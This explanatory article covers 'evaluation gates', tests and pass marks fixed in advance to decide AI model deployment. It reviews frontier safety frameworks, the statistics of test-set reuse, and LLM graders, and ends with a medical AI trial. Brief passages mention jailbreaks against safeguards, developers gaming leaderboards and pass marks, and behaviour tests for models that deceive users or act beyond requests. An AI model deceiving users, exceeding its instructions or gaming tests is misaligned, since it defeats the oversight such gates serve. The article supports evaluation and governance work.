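# Evaluation gates: deciding whether to deploy an AI model by tests and pass marks fixed in advance

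## What an evaluation gate is

An evaluation gate is a rule that ties a decision about an AI model, usually whether to release it, to the result of a specified test. Before anyone sees how the model scores, the people who write the rule choose the test, the passing result and what happens if the model fails.

Developers of the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, already test new models for dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons or with breaking into computers. But a test alone doesn't determine whether a model is released. A developer can look at an alarming score, conclude that the test was a bad one and go ahead, and outsiders can't tell whether it acted on good judgement or commercial haste. If the gate is published, they can compare the result with a rule that already existed, and the developer has to make any change to the pass mark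 publicly. The disadvantage is that gates are rigid. A test that measured something useful in January may measure very little by June, and people who know the pass mark can train models to meet it. Gates also miss harms that nobody wrote a test for.

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal took its present shape in September 2023 with METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, a non-profit then called ARC Evals that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wanted each developer to write down how much capability it could handle with its current protections, and at what point going further would be too dangerous. Developers would "gate scaling on concrete evaluations". According to METR, a good policy states which observations would call for a stop, which protections must hold until then, how the developer will catch early signs, what it will do if protections lag behind,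 and how outsiders can check all of it. People who disagreed about the danger could still agree on such a rule, since those who thought the danger remote would expect never to have to stop. METR added the condition that the evaluations be accurate enough, and warned that nobody yet knew whether tests could catch early signs without constant false alarms.

In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each agreed to publish the thresholds at which it would deem a risk "intolerable" and, according to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. That September, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) introduced the general form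 of such commitments, in which protections Y must be in place if a model has capability X, and the developer delays if they are not. By December 2025, twelve companies had published documents of this kind, usually called safety frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### The parts

A complete gate has these parts:

- a safety claim, the sentence the developer wants to be able to assert about the model;
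- a threat: who does the harm, by what means, and what they could manage without the model;
- an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for an ability or risk nobody can measure directly;
- a test that yields the indicator, with its elicitation settings, meaning the tools, prompts and computing budget that testers use to draw out the model's full ability;
- a pass mark, the number at which the outcome changes, and a safety margin between that number and the level thought to be dangerous;
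- a consequence for a pass and for a fail;
- a named person or body who decides;
- rules for an override (going ahead despite a fail) and for an amendment (changing the gate itself).

Most companies add a capability threshold between the claim and the indicator. This is a written description of an ability that would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a capable model, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its output, monitoring users and protecting its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

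Without rules on overrides and amendments, it is hard to hold anyone to a gate. An override leaves the rule in place and names someone as responsible for breaking it. An amendment changes the rule so that nothing is breached, which a developer under pressure will find more comfortable. One safeguard is to record, with each amendment, which results the developer had not yet seen. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment on markets of AI agents. The experiment's public log does this for three amendments to the plan. The researchers made one of them because a model provider rejected a setting the plan called for. Such changes are unavoidable, and the log lets a reader see that nobody made them to rescue a result.

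### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model cannot substantially help a novice attack computer networks. The gate below is an invented example. A checkpoint is a saved state of the model, and a token is a fragment of text about as long as a word. A SHA-256 hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters even one character of the file.

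```
GATE        cyber-novice, version 1.0
CLAIM       the model cannot substantially help a novice
            attack computer networks
MODEL       checkpoint with SHA-256 hash 9f3a...c1
TEST        simulated company network, version 2.1, 32 steps
SETTINGS    safeguards off; agent software version 4.0;
            100 million tokens per attempt
ATTEMPTS    60
DANGER      model completes the attack in 20% of attempts
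PASS MARK   95% upper bound on the completion rate is below 5%

wins  = number of attempts that complete all 32 steps
bound = upper_bound_95(wins, 60)

if hash, test version, settings or attempts differ:
    outcome = VOID (no release)
else if bound < 0.05:
    outcome = RELEASE
else:
    outcome = HOLD until the safeguards pass
              gate cyber-safeguards, version 1.0

DECIDES     head of safety, who records the outcome
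OVERRIDE    board vote, reasons published before release
AMENDMENT   new version number; applies only to models
            that nobody has yet tested
```

If the model completes none of the sixty attempts, the upper bound on its true completion rate is about 4.9% and it is deployed. A single completion raises the bound to about 7.7%, which means the model is not deployed. The gate therefore requires zero completions in sixty attempts. This rule is machine-checkable, meaning a program can compute the outcome from the test results without human judgement. But no program can check that passing this test makes the top-level claim true, and the developer has to make assumptions at every step from that claim to the test.

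The first assumptions come from translating "help a novice attack networks" into a capability, here the ability to carry out a whole attack unaided. A model that cannot do this might still greatly help a novice who supplies the two or three steps it gets stuck on. "Substantially" also needs a baseline for comparison. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises company thresholds because they often leave open whether a novice or an expert is using the model, and because most compare a new model with earlier AI instead of with people who have no AI. When each model is compared only with earlier AI, small increases in danger can add up to a large one without any model failing a gate. The invented gate doesn't state its baseline but should, for example a novice with a search engine and no AI model.

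Next, the developer chooses an indicator of the capability, here the completion rate on a simulated network. The Carnegie Endowment's essay ranks kinds of evidence about weapons advice, and the ranking also applies well to this case. The strongest evidence would come from an ideal experiment in which novices with and without the model attempt the real task. Laboratory approximations rank second, followed by studies in which a human expert plays the part of the model, and then quick automated tests. The quick tests support a claim of safety only because they are easier than the dangerous task, so a model that fails them is presumably some way from being able to do that task. But completing a 32-step attack alone is not clearly easier for a model than coaching a novice through one, so a more cautious developer would base the pass mark on partial completion, such as reaching step 16.

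Results from a real test of this kind suggest the caution is worthwhile. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collected scores on a 32-step corporate network range. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished in ten attempts. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in six. With a gate based on full completions, two months would have separated the last clean pass from a clear fail. The rule also needs to state the token budget, because otherwise a developer could pass by testing with a small one. In the same data, performance improved by up to 59% when testers raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, and it had not levelled off.

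The pass mark comes last. In the example, someone judged that danger begins at 20%, and the 5% mark leaves a margin below that. Both figures assume that an attacker gets few tries. At a 4% completion rate, a hundred independent attempts would give a 98% chance of at least one success. Whether a real attacker can make that many depends on how quickly defenders notice the early ones.

Anterola and colleagues avoid having to defend such a figure by setting the threshold at zero. The lowest rung of their proposed gate requires stronger safeguards when the lower confidence bound on the completion rate exceeds zero, at 100 million tokens, with fixed software and a number of trials registered in advance. They use the bound so that one lucky run does not decide the result, but the bound they chose (Clopper–Pearson, a standard exact method) rises above zero after a single success. Their rule requires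 evidence that the model can succeed before it calls for stronger safeguards, whereas the invented gate requires evidence that the completion rate is low before it lets the model through. Ten attempts without a completion would therefore not trigger their rule, although the true rate could still be as high as 26%. The invented gate would hold the model, because ten attempts are too few to show that the rate is low. Running fewer trials thus helps a developer under a lower-bound rule, while passing an upper-bound rule takes more trials.

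### Three strengths of pre-specification

Pre-specifying a gate means writing it down before the results are known, in a form that shows any later change. Developers can do this more or less firmly.

The weakest form of gate fixes only a threshold in words. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold, for instance, is a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm at severe scale. No outsider can compute whether a model has reached it. In a passage that METR reproduces, Microsoft defends this kind of wording because the science is young and qualitative thresholds leave room to adapt. That is a fair point about the science, but words are also easy to soften. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared two versions of Google DeepMind's document and found that a threshold for speeding up AI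 research had lost its 2x figure, changing from "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" relative to 2020–2024 rates to substantial acceleration from "historical rates".

A developer can go further and name the test. Readers then know what the model will face, and they can notice when the test stops being useful. Models now score about 93% on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and Anterola and colleagues exclude it as saturated, meaning that scores are too high to tell models apart. Naming the test still leaves details such as its format open. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats, such as multiple-choice and open-ended questions. If the developer picks the format after a trial run, a 90% pass mark does little to constrain the decision to deploy.

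In the strongest form, the developer freezes the test, the code and the pass mark, and publishes a hash of all three. This works even for secret tests, because the hash doesn't reveal the contents and an auditor who later receives the files can recompute it to check that nothing has changed. Researchers did this for several experiments in 2026. For example, *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked each test specification to a hash, and an automatic check recomputes the hash whenever anyone proposes a change to the files.

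Those experiments also revealed weak points. A hash proves that a file has not changed, but "it does not prove when" somebody wrote it, as *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) puts it. That study relies on the dated history of its files to show that the first plan came 77 minutes before the first data. Readers have to trust the owner of a private archive about its dates, a limit that *Layered Mutability* (2026) acknowledges for its own pilot. A public timestamping service would remove the need for that trust. The pilot also had a mismatch between its written rule and its code. The rule required an effect in both of two model families before the main study could go ahead, while the code would have accepted an effect in any single test condition. The mismatch did no harm because every condition passed, but a company that fixes its policy in prose and its test in software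 could easily end up with a test that doesn't match the policy.

### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

Gates also differ in what they measure, and this changes who benefits from a bad test.

A capability gate blocks release when a model scores high, so weak elicitation makes release more likely. Testers who allow few tools or stop early can get a low score even if they are honest. METR found commitments to elicit a model's full capability in only seven of the twelve published policies. Even so, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show that a model had crossed a threshold.

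Once that happens, the argument turns to safeguards and how often attackers get past them. A gate on safeguards might require that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get a model to break its own rules) succeed. The developer benefits from weak attackers here, because they make the gate easier to pass. The Carnegie Endowment's essay suggests that a dedicated team, perhaps from outside the company, try to break the safeguards and certify them only if it fails. Stelling and colleagues would pair each capability mark with a safeguard mark that must be met once the model reaches that capability. The HOLD line in the invented example does the same.

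Gates on behaviour test what a model does when nobody is attacking it, such as whether it deceives its users or takes actions they did not ask for. The tester needs conditions so similar to ordinary use that the model cannot distinguish them. Drawing out the model's best performance does not help, because the model may act differently in a product. Developers have done less with behaviour gates than with any other kind. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds for misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) "exploratory" and attaches no criteria for acceptable risk to them.

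### Binding and advisory gates

A gate is binding if its result stands unless somebody invokes the override, and advisory if a person considers the result along with other inputs and then decides. The invented gate is binding, because the head of safety can only record what the program computed. Anterola and colleagues intend theirs to be advisory. They describe it as a tripwire for setting and auditing thresholds, "not a standalone release rule", and leave deployment decisions to each company's own risk assessment and governance review.

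There is a case for making a gate advisory, because release is seldom a yes-or-no decision. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes deployment protocols as settling whether, how and under what conditions a system is released. A model that would be too dangerous to release with downloadable weights may be acceptable behind an account check, and a single number does not capture that difference well. But an advisory gate gives outsiders little to check, because a developer can consider the result and still make any decision.

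METR's 2023 proposal would hold a developer to its own limit but allow an exception. The developer could continue past the limit if it believed its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had exhausted other remedies. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. Few companies would want to make that announcement, so the requirement discourages them from using the exception.

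### What companies have written down

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The scores reflect how fully each document meets the criteria, but they don't directly measure what the company does in practice. The graders also acknowledge that reasonable people could score some passages differently.

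| What the framework should contain | Result across twelve companies |
|---|---|
| Numerical capability thresholds | 8 score 10% or below |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | none scores above 10% |
| Measures of assurance against loss of control | 8 score 0% |
| Firm policy to halt if safeguards fall short | 8 score 25% or below; none above 50% |
| Protocol for go/no-go decisions | 10 score 50% or above |

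So at most four frameworks contain numerical capability thresholds to any real extent, and none sets a usable number for safeguards against misuse. METR singles out two companies, xAI and Magic, for relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The last row of the table is an exception, because most companies describe fairly well who makes the release decision and by what procedure, though very few say which result would settle it. METR's count is more favorable because it recorded only whether an element was present. It found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting deployment also in nine. Stelling and colleagues marked down phrases such as "may consider", and many of the conditions are worded that way.

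Stelling and colleagues conclude that final authority "typically rests with executive leadership", but they don't give an exact count. OpenAI's document makes its leadership responsible for all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks". The version of Anthropic's policy they assessed gave the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for having a board committee that oversees such decisions, and OpenAI's board may reverse what the executives decide. Judging by the documents, little would prevent an executive at the other ten companies from going ahead after a failed test.

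The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks, but that these still "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds", independent audits and clear decision authority. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the index's reviewers also said that all of these companies except xAI had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and called this "moving the goalposts". These changes were amendments in the sense used here, and companies differed greatly in how openly they made them. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the softer wording that xAI and Google DeepMind adopted in 2025, whereas Anthropic published its reasons at length when, in February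 2026, it removed its promise to pause unilaterally.

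## A test server that treats a pass as a statistical claim

The hypothetical gate for network attacks released a model only if sixty attempts gave enough evidence that its completion rate was low. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a server that works on the same principle. The server calculates how many test examples a written condition requires, then uses that condition to accept or reject each new version of a machine-learning model. The models were ordinary classifiers, such as one that labels the emotion in a chat message, so a wrong decision did little harm.

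The ease.ml/ci server adapts continuous integration, in which programmers merge changes into a shared code base and a server runs a fixed set of tests after every change. An ordinary software test usually gives the same result each time, but a model's accuracy on a test set is an estimate that would differ slightly with another sample of examples. ease.ml/ci therefore attaches a margin of error and an error probability to every verdict. This approach has not become routine. One practitioner in *Continuous Integration Practices in Machine Learning Projects* (2025) still described best practices as "less defined" for machine learning than for other software.

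### Writing the condition

A condition uses three quantities: *n*, the accuracy of the new version; *o*, the accuracy of the old one; and *d*, the share of test examples on which the two give different answers. A team writes it in a short script such as this one:

```
ml:
  - condition   : n - o > 0.02 +/- 0.01
  - reliability : 0.9999
  - mode        : fp-free
  - adaptivity  : full
  - steps       : 32
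```

The new version must beat the old one by more than 2 percentage points. The tolerance after the +/- sign requires the server to estimate the gain to within one point, and the reliability setting caps the probability of missing that margin at 0.0001. The adaptivity line sets whether the developers see the results, and the last line sets the number of versions to be tested on the same test set at 32. Teams can also combine conditions, and many added `d < 0.1 +/- 0.01`, which stops an update from changing more than a tenth of the model's answers. The language allows only addition, subtraction and multiplication by a constant, so it cannot express ratios, but the server can work out the sample size for any condition a team writes.

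Because the estimate may be off by a point, some results are inconclusive. If the server measures a gain above 3 points, the true gain almost certainly exceeds 2 and the condition holds. If it measures less than 1 point, the condition fails. Anything between counts as unknown, and the server then rejects the version in `fp-free` mode (free of false positives, meaning false passes) or accepts it in `fn-free` mode (free of false negatives, meaning false failures). In `fp-free` mode, a version with a true gain of 2.5 points meets the condition but will usually fail, and developers can only count on passing if the true gain is at least 4 points. Renggli and colleagues pair `fn-free` with minimum-quality conditions, which are mainly meant to catch serious mistakes. A gate against dangerous abilities needs `fp-free`, since a false pass there does more harm than a delay.

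*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a newer gate for applications built on language models. It requires 80% on task success and 95% on safety. It also has a middle outcome, in which a person decides if a build misses a mark but reaches at least 70% of it (66.5% for safety). That band is a fixed share of the pass mark, so it doesn't narrow as the team adds test cases.

### How many examples a verdict needs

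Suppose the server tests a model on N examples, drawn independently and at random. Each answer scores 1 or 0, and the average is the estimated accuracy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits the chance that this average exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε:

P(error greater than ε) ≤ e^(−2Nε²)

The team chooses δ, the error probability it will accept, and sets the right-hand side equal to it. Taking logarithms gives 2Nε² = ln(1/δ), and therefore

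N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, the numerator is about 9.21 and the denominator 0.0002, so the server needs about 46,000 labelled examples. The formula covers errors in only one direction, which is enough when a team worries only about false passes. Halving the tolerance quadruples the number of examples, while making an error ten times less likely adds only about 11,500. Comparing two models takes even more examples, because the server has to estimate both accuracies, each to within half the tolerance.

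### Why a test set wears out

The formula assumes that the developers built the model without knowledge of the test examples. That holds for the first version. But if they learn that it failed, they can adjust the next version, and over many rounds they will tend to keep changes that happen to suit this test set.

If developers don't see the test results, reusing the test set requires relatively few extra examples. The chance of at least one wrong verdict in 32 is at most the sum of the 32 separate chances, so allowing each verdict an error probability of δ/32 keeps the overall probability at or below δ. This raises the number of examples needed from 46,000 to about 63,000. To keep the results hidden, ease.ml/ci accepts every version and emails the real results to an address the developers can't access.

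When developers do see each result, Renggli and colleagues count the possible sequences of answers. They treat a developer as a fixed procedure whose next model depends only on the starting model and the answers so far. Thirty-two pass/fail answers allow 2^32 sequences, about 4.3 billion, and the guarantee has to hold for whichever one occurs, so the server replaces δ with δ/2^32. The number of examples required depends on the logarithm of δ, so it rises only to about 157,000, whereas a fresh test set for every version would take two million. Each pass/fail answer adds about 3,500 examples. If the server instead reported accuracy to the nearest percentage point, each answer could take about a hundred values and would add about 23,000.

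Another arrangement needs fewer test examples and would suit a safety gate. The server tells developers when a version fails, but as soon as a version passes, the server retires the test set and requests a new one. While a test set is in use, the only possible history is an unbroken run of failures, so there are at most 32 histories to cover and 63,000 examples suffice. This works only if the developers learn nothing except that a version failed. A company trying to repair an unsafe model will want to read the answers that failed, and once it has, the calculation no longer applies.

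### Getting by with fewer labels

The team at ETH Zurich and its partners judged 30,000 to 60,000 labels a month acceptable, since two to four engineers could produce them in a day at two seconds each. A tolerance of one point required more labels than that. To test a condition on the difference between two models, the basic method needed about 267,000 examples for 32 versions if results were withheld and 642,000 if they were shown.

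These numbers can be lower if successive versions disagree on at most 10% of examples, because their difference in accuracy then varies far less from sample to sample than Hoeffding's inequality allows for. Bennett's inequality takes the smaller variance into account and lowers the requirement to 29,000 examples with results withheld and 67,000 with results shown. The server can check the 10% limit without labels by comparing the two versions' answers. People then need to label only the examples on which the versions disagree, about 2,200 for each new version. That figure covers a single test; correcting for 32 versions would raise it to about 2,900 even with results withheld.

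Renggli and colleagues tested the server by replaying eight successive models from a 2019 competition on recognising emotions in text. Hoeffding's inequality would have required 44,268 test examples for a tolerance of two percentage points, but the organisers had published only 5,509. With the server's methods for reducing the number needed, 5,509 were enough at a reliability of 0.998. Under all three conditions they tried, the server kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth, which the developers would have wanted it to accept. The seventh did better than the eighth on the test data.

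The savings depend on comparing each version with its predecessor, so small losses can add up. Small increases in danger can add up in the same way when companies compare each model only with earlier AI. A condition that lets each version lose up to one point would permit a loss of 32 points over 32 versions. A safety gate could use this comparison for routine updates, but it would also need a fixed limit on the failure rate.

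### Limiting what developers learn

The idea of counting histories comes from earlier work on reusing data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed how badly reuse can mislead. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples (data kept aside for checking), each with 10,000 random attributes, and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier, which had a measured accuracy of over 63% on the same holdout set.

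Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the holdout data. When the analyst submits a classifier, the algorithm compares its accuracy on the training and holdout sets. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they were close. If they differ, it returns the holdout figure with random noise added and deducts one unit from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The analyst can ask an enormous number of questions as long as few of them reveal a difference. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%, although the researchers used looser settings than their proof requires. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the method can handle grows only with the square of the size of the holdout set.

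Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied competition leaderboards, where entrants submit repeatedly to improve a public score. Their algorithm publishes a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A score between 0 and 1 can rise by a margin of 0.01 at most a hundred times, so even thousands of submissions reveal little. To test the algorithm, they submitted random guesses, kept those that scored better than half and combined them by majority vote. Under the leaderboard method used by Kaggle, a competition company, the combined entry scored far above chance, though it did no better than chance on fresh data. Under the Ladder, the bias was small. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition, the rankings hardly changed. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the replay shows that the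 method doesn't harm honest entrants, but not how much it would help if there were more overfitting. A company could also get around the method by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of examples required grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

### Zero failures in 299 prompts

Safety tests usually look for a failure rate close to zero, so they need fewer prompts. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, its chance of passing N independent prompts in a row is 0.99^N, which first drops below 5% at N = 299. Zero failures in 299 prompts therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 prompts, because it has to cover accuracies near 50%, where results vary most. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) gives the general bound on the failure rate, 1 −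 ε^(1/N), where ε now stands for the accepted chance of error. Showing a rate below one in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 prompts without a failure.

A zero-failure rule rejects many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, would fail the 299-prompt test 78% of the time. Developers might therefore prefer a rule such as "fewer than 5 failures in 100 prompts", which sounds like a limit of 5%. But a model with a true failure rate of 6% passes that rule about 28% of the time. If the gate instead requires the 95% upper bound to be below 5%, it can allow at most one failure in 100, and the same model passes about 1.5% of the time.

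Repeated tries weaken both rules. In three independent tries, the 6% model has about a 62% chance of getting fewer than 5 failures at least once, and about a 4.5% chance of passing the stricter rule at least once. A gate can correct for this if it fixes the number of tries in advance. With three tries allowed, each try must produce 408 clean results instead of 299. The invented gate in the previous section has no such limit, so after a HOLD the developer could keep submitting new checkpoints.

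*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, before releasing Llama 4. The site let some providers withdraw scores and publish only the best. If 27 variants, each with a completion rate of exactly 5%, took the sixty-attempt network test independently, at least one would pass about 72% of the time. The US standards agency NIST started an evaluation programme in July 2026 that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, keeps its test data from developers. That stops developers from training models on the answers, but a gate run this way would still need to count submissions, because each extra one raises the chance that one passes by chance.

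A tester can also get extra tries within a single test by adding prompts until the bound looks good and then stopping. Pollanen warns that the ordinary bound is not valid under such re-checking. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a confidence sequence, a wider kind of bound that remains valid however often the tester checks the results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that even without re-checking, the usual error bars are far too narrow on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. If there are no failures, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, however many prompts the tester tried.

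### Prompts that fail together

All these figures assume that the prompts are independent, which they seldom are. Suppose a team thinks of 30 harmful requests and writes ten paraphrases of each. If a model treats all the paraphrases of a request alike, the 300 prompts provide only as much information as 30, and zero failures show only that the failure rate is below 9.5%. *evalci* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that error bars that account for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times as wide as the usual ones. Tripling the width of an error bar is equivalent to using a ninth of the examples. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) propose models that estimate the difficulty of each item and show how much each source of variation contributes.

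Whole tests can also miss the same problems. In the self-testing gate, two measures, success and helpfulness, ranked 38 runs identically because they used the same logic to detect problems, and the team merged the two measures. Pollanen calculated how such overlap affects a gate that requires a model to pass every test. In the example, flawed candidates outnumber good ones by 100 to 1, and each test passes a flawed candidate 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. For 99% of the released models to be good, the gate needs 8 tests if their errors are independent, 74 if the correlation between them is 0.3, and 5,182 if it is 0.5. With 5,182 tests, fewer than one in ten good models passes. These calculations use a simple model, but they suggest that a team gains more from one test of a new kind than from many similar ones.

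### Graders that make mistakes

Nobody can read tens of thousands of answers by hand, so developers often have another language model grade them. The rate at which the grader flags answers then differs from the true failure rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the classical relation, which for failures becomes

flagged rate = (share of failures caught × failure rate) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − failure rate))

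A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers will flag 2.88% of the answers from a model that fails 1% of the time, and 2% of the answers from a model that never fails. Even the model that never fails has only a 0.2% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a flag. A grader that raises no false alarms but misses a fifth of the failures biases the test in the developer's favour, because zero flags in 299 prompts then show only that the failure rate is below 1.25%.

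*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by moving the pass mark. In the first example, the mark rises from 1% to 2.88%, then comes down again to allow for uncertainty about the grader's error rates, which are estimated from a small set of human-labelled answers. For rare failures, that uncertainty can be larger than the difference the test has to detect. If people label 100 harmless answers, the standard error on a false-alarm rate of 2% is 1.4 points, but the gap between a perfect model and one at the limit is only 0.88 points. The method works better for more common failures. The researchers illustrate it with a limit of 25% and acknowledge that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

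Developers also have to redo the correction for each new model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* shows that a grader's error rates can depend on what it reads, so a developer generally cannot measure those rates on one agent and apply them to the next. It recommends that people audit a random sample each time. Human labels also contain errors, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that these errors carry over into the estimate of the grader's accuracy.

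### Attackers choose their prompts

Even a correct average failure rate can hide how much risk an attacker poses. A rate of 1% could mean that the model fails once in a hundred attempts on every prompt, or that it fails every time on one prompt in a hundred. A test that tries each prompt once cannot distinguish these cases. In the second case, an attacker who finds a prompt that always works can reuse and share it. Nearly every later attack can then succeed, while the average over the test set stays at 1%.

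This problem grows with the number of queries a model answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that safety tests typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use answer billions a day. A model that fails on one harmful request in 100,000 would almost certainly pass the 299-prompt test, but would then fail about ten times in a million such requests.

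Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to forecast the risk from the worst query rather than the average one. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it refuses almost every time. They then take the ten highest probabilities, fit a line that relates them to the number of queries, and extend it to the number expected in use. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk about a third of the time. A gate could base its pass mark on such a forecast, with a margin of at least a factor of ten. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly calculates the chance that at least one of many future queries exceeds a chosen level of risk. If each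 query has a 99.99% chance of staying below that level, 10,000 queries still have a 63% chance of including at least one above it.

Both methods assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues say that their simulated attackers do not adapt. A real attacker who rewrites a prompt after each refusal is not drawing from a fixed set, so neither the 299-prompt bound nor the forecast covers what they will find. To test against such attackers, a developer needs testers who search the same way, and the result depends on their skill and how long they keep trying.

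## A medical AI trial with pass marks fixed in advance

A medical trial can measure an error rate without imitating a determined attacker, because patients don't try to fool a diagnostic system. In 2017 the company IDx ran such a trial of IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, damage that can lead to blindness. IDx had discussed the pass marks with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the trial. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. It was the first AI system in any field of medicine that the agency allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the images.

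### The trial

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at ten primary care practices. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures for the AI system, IDx-DR, after four hours of training. At the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take wider, stereoscopic pictures and a scan of the retina's thickness. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin then graded those photographs by majority vote without seeing IDx-DR's results. A patient counted as having the disease if the readers found swelling in the central retina or more than mild retinopathy.

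IDx could not adjust the system during the trial. An outside contractor locked the software, held the images and results in escrow, and gave IDx no access to them until the data were final. The statisticians did not see the system's outputs either, and nobody analysed the results part-way through.

Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had the disease, and IDx-DR flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the 621 without it. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients a test flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears. The main results below come from a statistical model chosen in advance. For specificity, the model corrects for the recruitment of extra high-risk patients partway through the trial, so the figures differ slightly from the raw counts.

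| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Published endpoint | 85% | 82.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8–91.2% | 88.3–92.7% |

An almost identical system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the lower sensitivity in the trial to the clinic staff's poorer photographs, a reference standard that covered more of the retina, and a less selective sample of patients. The system in the trial still found a larger share of cases than the ophthalmologists in three earlier studies, who found 33%, 34% and 73% by examining the eye directly.

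### Which hypothesis the trial tested

To succeed, the trial had to rule out two null hypotheses, that sensitivity was below 75% and that specificity was below 77.5%, each with a 2.5% chance of a false pass. This meant that the lower end of each 95% confidence interval had to lie above the figure in the table's first row. Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its "superiority endpoints" of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Those higher figures were the test's alternative hypotheses, chosen to reflect the expected enrolment and the regulator's requirements.

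Both intervals easily met that condition, and the interval for specificity was also entirely above 82.5%. But the interval for sensitivity started at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be a few points below 85%, even though the best estimate was above it. To show that sensitivity was above 85% with the same confidence as the trial showed it was above 75%, IDx-DR would have had to flag about 179 of the 198 diseased patients instead of 173.

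Flagging about 161 would have been enough to reject the 75% hypothesis. If the system had flagged 165, it would have passed the statistical test, but its observed sensitivity of 83% would have fallen short of the published endpoint. The FDA would then have had to decide how much the shortfall mattered. A gate that names only a figure of 85% doesn't settle whether such a result passes. The rule has to specify whether the estimate or the confidence bound must exceed the pass mark, as the invented network gate does.

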